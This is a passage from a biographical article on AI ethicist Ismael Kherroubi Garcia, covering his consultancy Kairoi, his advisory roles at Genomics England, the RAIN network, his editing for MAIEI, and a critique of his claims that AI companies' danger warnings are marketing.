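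Kherroubi Garcia and Pimentel wrote the framework. In *Leveraging Machines for Meaning* (2024), which announced it, IWBI credits Kairoi as co-developer and says the method uses Kairoi's AI Ethics Canvas. The canvas contains four "pillars" of responsible AI: better communications, relevant technical solutions, meaningful public engagement and robust governance. These closely match the services Kairoi sells.

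*AI Framework for Healthy Built Environments* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2025) divides its framework into two levels. The lower is a minimum standard made up of the ten principles of the United Nations Global Compact, a code of conduct for business. The authors match each principle with a way AI could breach it or a precaution to take. Under the right to collective bargaining, for example, they warn that employers may use AI to monitor staff and obstruct unions. Under child labour, they note that data-labelling services have hired young teenagers.

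The upper level consists of aspirations, for which the team used the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The team considered each goal relevant to buildings alongside the four pillars and asked what an organisation could do about it, which produced 36 activities. Industry leaders discussed the document at a round table in May 2024, and Kherroubi Garcia reports that they welcomed its attention to AI's environmental footprint.

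A dispute in New York shows the purpose of the pillar on public engagement. Pimentel and Kherroubi Garcia write that in October 2018, tenants of an apartment complex learned from a state housing agency that their landlord wanted to install facial recognition at the front door, without having consulted them. More than 300 residents filed a complaint with the authorities the following January, and the landlord eventually dropped the plan. Asking the tenants first would have saved everyone trouble, but a voluntary framework gives them no similar way to complain if a landlord asks their opinion and then ignores it.

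### Do the tools change what people do?

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the interview questions, the policy template or the buildings framework. Kairoi's case study lists benefits such as "future-proof workforces" but has no figures on how many employers use the questions or how the people they hired behaved afterwards. Stanford's ethics review, by contrast, came with a study of its first year.

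In May 2023, Kherroubi Garcia opened a public thread under the username Ismael-KG, asking readers whether the questions properly assess their criteria. One other person replied, after helping to format the columns. The translations of the ChatGPT policy are a slightly better sign, since somebody thought the template worth adapting, but they do not show that the policy has led any employee to use ChatGPT more carefully.

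It would not be difficult to test the questions. A large employer could use them in half of its recruitment rounds, then compare how often the two groups of new staff report problems with AI tools or paste confidential data into them. Until someone does this, the case for Kairoi's tools is that they are cheap and sensible, which is enough reason to try them but not to use them in place of checks on the AI systems themselves.

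### Kairoi in 2025 and 2026

The firm was still active, at least in name, in early 2026. *Ten simple rules for good model-sharing practices* (Kherroubi Garcia, Erdmann and colleagues, 2025) lists his affiliation as Kairoi Ltd, London. He is the first of the paper's 22 authors, who include researchers from NASA and several American universities.

Kherroubi Garcia also lists Kairoi as his affiliation in *FIP Check*, a February 2026 paper by Kang, Graybeal and colleagues on the FAIR principles, which he had earlier summarised for NASA. The paper presents a tool that scores the standards and services a data repository uses to meet those principles. The team tried it on seven biomedical repositories as part of a project with US federal funding. They acknowledge that they have done no formal statistical evaluation and that nobody outside the team has reviewed the weights behind the scores.

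His title varies between sources, but this doesn't suggest that his role changed. He is "founder and CEO" in Gordon's 2023 interview and in his own January 2025 article, and "Founder & Executive Director" on his longer CV. The 2026 paper gives only the firm's name, so it doesn't show what his title was by then or how much consulting Kairoi still did.

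## Advisory, community and editorial roles, and present work

Outside his consultancy, Kherroubi Garcia advises Genomics England, co-leads a network called RAIN, and has edited and written for MAIEI. Much of this work is about how people who neither build nor buy a technology can influence its use.

### Genomics England

Kherroubi Garcia joined Genomics England's Participant Panel in early 2022 and its Ethics Advisory Committee later that year, according to the organisation's profile, *Ismael Kherroubi García*. Genomics England works with the National Health Service to bring genomics, the study of a person's complete DNA, into healthcare. It also looks after the National Genomic Research Library, a collection of participants' data for research.

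The Panel brings research participants' experience and views into decisions about data, services and healthcare. According to Genomics England's *The Participant Panel*, the Panel oversees who can access participants' data, how Genomics England stores it and what people use it for. It also helps the NHS design genomic services and works with researchers and the communities that may benefit from their research to agree on priorities. It advises the board and takes part in decisions on other committees.

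The Ethics Advisory Committee gives the board independent ethical advice and oversees the organisation's programmes, processes and partnerships. Genomics England's *Ethics Advisory Committee* lists 14 members, mostly academics and health specialists. Kherroubi Garcia is one of two who represent the Participant Panel. The committee is currently working on consent as a lifelong relationship. For example, a child whose parents agreed to their participation may see things differently at 16, and an adult who agreed may later lose the capacity to decide. *Looking before we leap* similarly argues for returning to AI projects after their first approval.

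Genomics England describes both bodies as advisory, so they probably can't refuse a project as a REC can. But the Panel has a permanent route to the board and a say in who uses the data. The supporters in Kherroubi Garcia's example of a charity chatbot had neither.

### RAIN and We and AI

RAIN is one of the networks run by Fellows, as the Royal Society of Arts (RSA) calls its members. The RSA says the network aims to inform the responsible development, adoption and governance of AI. It does not say when RAIN began or who belongs to it, but RAIN existed by November 2025, when MAIEI described Kherroubi Garcia as its founder. He now calls himself "Founder & Co-lead".

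Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, a column RAIN produces with MAIEI, explains the network's idea of responsible AI with a diagram of four rings. The life cycle of an AI system is at the centre. Around it are the people with a stake in the system, then the stories people tell about AI and the ways they govern it. The outer ring holds four futures that RAIN wants:

- **Harmonious knowledge systems.** Science learns from other forms of knowledge, such as oral histories, and from other languages and cultures.
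- **Attuned to nature.** AI does minimal harm to the environment, or benefits it.
- **Intentional social impacts.** Developers assess the effects of their work in advance, and someone answers for mistakes.
- **Equitable innovations.** AI solves real problems, and profit comes second.

Few people would object to any of these, but the diagram doesn't help when two of them conflict. A medical model might meet a real need but use a lot of electricity. Oxford's ethics workshop got stuck on the same kind of question.

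Apart from the column, RAIN's main activity in 2026 was a series of workshops called "Crafting Participatory Tech Futures". The series began in Montreal in June at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and continued at London Data Week and in two online sessions. CODATA's *Crafting Participatory Tech Futures Online Workshops, 20 and 23 July!* advertised the online sessions to researchers who work with data. Participants draw on their own experience rather than theory to discuss futures they would find meaningful, then invent stories about how to get there. Kherroubi Garcia hosted the third workshop with Steph Wright. The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Network's *Crafting Participatory Tech Futures* invites participants to contribute to a report on all four workshops.

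We and AI, a non-profit founded by Duarte, supported the workshop at FAccT. In *As the AI Bubble Deflates*, Duarte (2024) says that it wants a larger and more diverse group of people to be able to contribute to decisions about AI. It also runs Better Images of AI, a free library of alternatives to stock images of robots. Kherroubi Garcia had worked with We and AI through Kairoi by 2023, and he uses its ideas in his column. He appears to be a collaborator rather than a member of its staff.

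### Editing and writing for MAIEI

Abhishek Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) in 2018. According to its *About* page, the institute aims to give citizens, policymakers and business leaders the knowledge to shape AI. It published Kherroubi Garcia's summary of *Looking before we leap* in 2023, and in 2025 he co-edited its main publication, the *State of AI Ethics Report*.

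The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI, 2025) released *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 7*, *AI at the Crossroads*, on 4 November 2025. It contains 48 essays in 17 chapters by 58 contributors, and lists Kherroubi Garcia as co-editor and contributor. He was also involved through his business, because MAIEI produced the volume in partnership with Kairoi, according to *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8 (2026): Call for Contributors*.

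He signed an article about the volume as MAIEI's "Editorial Manager". In the article, *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 7*, Wright, Kherroubi Garcia and Baritugo (2025) complain that conversations about AI move from one billion-dollar investment to the next and rarely cover how the money affects people's work and communities. They highlight essays that do cover these effects. Representatives of the Canadian actors' union ACTRA describe the AI protections it has agreed on consent, compensation and control. Denise Williams, a former head of the First Nations Technology Council, asks how a system will affect "our languages, lands, and grandchildren". The article appeared in a sponsored supplement and is partly an advertisement, but Kherroubi Garcia and his co-authors admit that the volume does not represent everyone AI affects.

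Butalid and Wright (2026) alone edited *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)*, which came out on 10 November 2026. They thank Kherroubi Garcia among MAIEI's team members, supporters and advisers, but do not list him as a contributor or say what he did.

The column *Tech Futures* began in February 2026. Its stated aim is to challenge mainstream stories about AI, on the view that research is a better source than industry leaders. Kherroubi Garcia's byline is on nine of the first ten instalments in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's list.

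| Date in 2026 | Columns signed by Kherroubi Garcia |
|---|---|
| 3 February | Co-opting Research and Education |
| 16 February | Diversity of Thought and Experience: The UN's Scientific Panel on AI |
| 2 March | The threat of AI-generated code to the world's digital infrastructure |
| 16 March | The Fossil Fuels Playbook for Big Tech: Part I |
| 30 March | The Fossil Fuels Playbook for Big Tech: Part II |
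| 13 April | AI For and Against Knowledge |
| 28 April | Crafting Participatory Tech Futures |
| 11 May | Better Imagination for Better Tech Futures |
| 8 June | At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt |

Sarah Ruth and Marion Meyers wrote the other one, "Introducing the Resist List", which appeared on 26 May. The June column was still the newest in October.

### Epistemic humility and public participation

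Epistemic humility means recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Kherroubi Garcia's biography in Volume 7 traces his interest in it to his master's research on multidisciplinary teams. He explains the idea most fully in his column of 16 February, using an image from the philosopher Mary Midgley. She compared human life to a huge, badly lit aquarium that we can see only through small windows. The fish keep swimming out of view, and anyone who refuses to combine what people see through different windows will get into trouble. Kherroubi Garcia extends the comparison to everything scientists study.

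He applies it to the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members took up their posts that month. The UN announced 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Kherroubi Garcia recounted the members by where they live and found that more than half were in Europe and North America, including nine in the United States. Africa's count fell from eight to three. He worries that technology carries its makers' values, so a few rich countries could impose theirs on everyone. He still welcomes the panel, partly because people who move abroad keep the experience they grew up with. By his own standard, the panel's narrow range of disciplines is a bigger weakness, since computer scientists and engineers dominate and it has one philosopher and one lawyer.

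If everyone sees only part of a problem, the people a technology affects will know things that its developers do not. This is a good reason to ask them, but they see only part of it too. The New York tenants who opposed facial recognition at their front door knew what it would be like to live with, but somebody would have had to test the system to find out how often it would mistake one resident for another.

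In April he discussed the feeling that AI is inevitable, which he blames on top-down decisions by political leaders, technology billionaires and executives. He sets out four responses from Duarte and her colleagues at We and AI. People can resist by organising against harmful uses, as American film workers did in their 2023 strike. They can refuse AI in a particular setting, such as a classroom, or reclaim it by building tools around a community's needs. They can also reimagine it, drawing on older and marginalised forms of knowledge to design something different. He finds this last response the most abstract and "the most visionary", and RAIN based its workshops on it.

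The film strike is the most persuasive of his examples because the studios could not carry on as usual without the strikers. RAIN's workshops have no such leverage. They bring together people from universities, civil society and non-profits, many of whom probably already care about the subject, and no company or government has to act on the report. Genomics England's Panel, on which he sits, is a better model of participation than the workshops because it is part of the organisation that makes the decisions.

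### Hype, fear and "vapourware"

Kherroubi Garcia and Pimentel titled their article *Moving Beyond the Hype*. Duarte defines AI hype as exaggeration that misrepresents what AI can do, and says some researchers also count stories of AI wiping out humanity as hype. Kherroubi Garcia's June column is about this second kind, but he uses two older terms from the computer industry.

The first is FUD, short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer, coined it in the 1970s to describe how IBM's sales staff put customers off his own company's machines. The second is "vapourware", a 1983 term for good ideas that a company has not fully implemented. Kherroubi Garcia applies it to firms that undermine a competitor by boasting about their own future products. He cites a lawsuit in which the owners of DR-DOS, a rival to Microsoft's operating system, accused Microsoft of both tactics.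 Microsoft settled for an estimated $275 million.

He argues that AI companies have adapted the method by advertising the danger of their own products. OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because people might misuse it, and in April 2026 Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview, citing its increased capabilities. He thinks these announcements persuade the public that only the company that built a dangerous tool can be trusted to control it, and even to shape its regulation.

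Companies do have this incentive, and his history is a good reason to be suspicious of them, but a company can also profit from a true warning. By his own account, Anthropic warned that a general release of Mythos Preview could lead to serious cybersecurity threats, and set up a consortium, Project Glasswing, to help the security industry prepare. If the model can do what Anthropic says, "vapourware" is the wrong word for it, and the company was right to worry about who would use it. Kherroubi Garcia discusses the company's motives but not whether the warning is correct.

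Some of the warnings also come from people with no product to sell. His examples include the 2023 call for a six-month pause, but it came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. On 1 July 2026, the UN panel he had welcomed as an ally published its first findings. The United Nations (2026) summarised them as a warning that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities.

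In his first column, Kherroubi Garcia criticises Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for dismissing talk of catastrophe, and points out that Huang is also a chief executive with a story to sell. So he distrusts both executives who call AI dangerous and those who say it isn't. This is a consistent view of their motives, but it gives readers no way to tell which of them is right. He also advocates epistemic humility, yet in June he makes a very confident claim about other people's motives when he writes that FUD should not be seen as "anything but a way to manufacture public trust".

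His most direct challenge to claims about AI's abilities is in the first column. He calls superintelligence a "speculative threat" and treats executives' talk of AI at "PhD level" as part of a campaign against science. He does not say exactly what the models cannot do. Whatever the executives' motives, the models did have real abilities, at least in mathematics. In July 2025, the summer before he wrote, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Olympiad does not test research, so this result alone does not settle the "PhD level" claim. But a year later, the UN panel warned about abilities that were still growing.

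His argument is stronger on education, where a more capable model may do more harm. He quotes a warning from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that students who use AI may finish their work faster but understand it less deeply. The warning is about AI that removes the effort needed for learning, or that teachers use without a clear purpose. Kherroubi Garcia makes the broader claim that the industry's tools undermine learning, which the quoted passage does not establish.

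His argument about who should decide does not depend on how capable AI is. Schools and employers could force poor tools on people who had no say even if AI were as limited as he suggests, and if it is as powerful as its makers say, the same decisions affect more people and are harder to reverse. He notes that technology companies supply 60% of the free material on the UK government's AI Skills Hub. Citizens who want to judge these companies' products need independent teaching, however good the products are. His case would be stronger if he accepted what the systems can do and dropped the suggestion that talk of danger is mainly a sales technique.

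### Present roles

In 2026 Kherroubi Garcia was still founder and co-lead of RAIN and founder and chief executive of Kairoi, the titles he used in MAIEI's June column. In March, Genomics England listed him as a member of the Participant Panel and the Ethics Advisory Committee. He co-edited Volume 7 for MAIEI, and the acknowledgement in Volume 8 does not give him a current title there.
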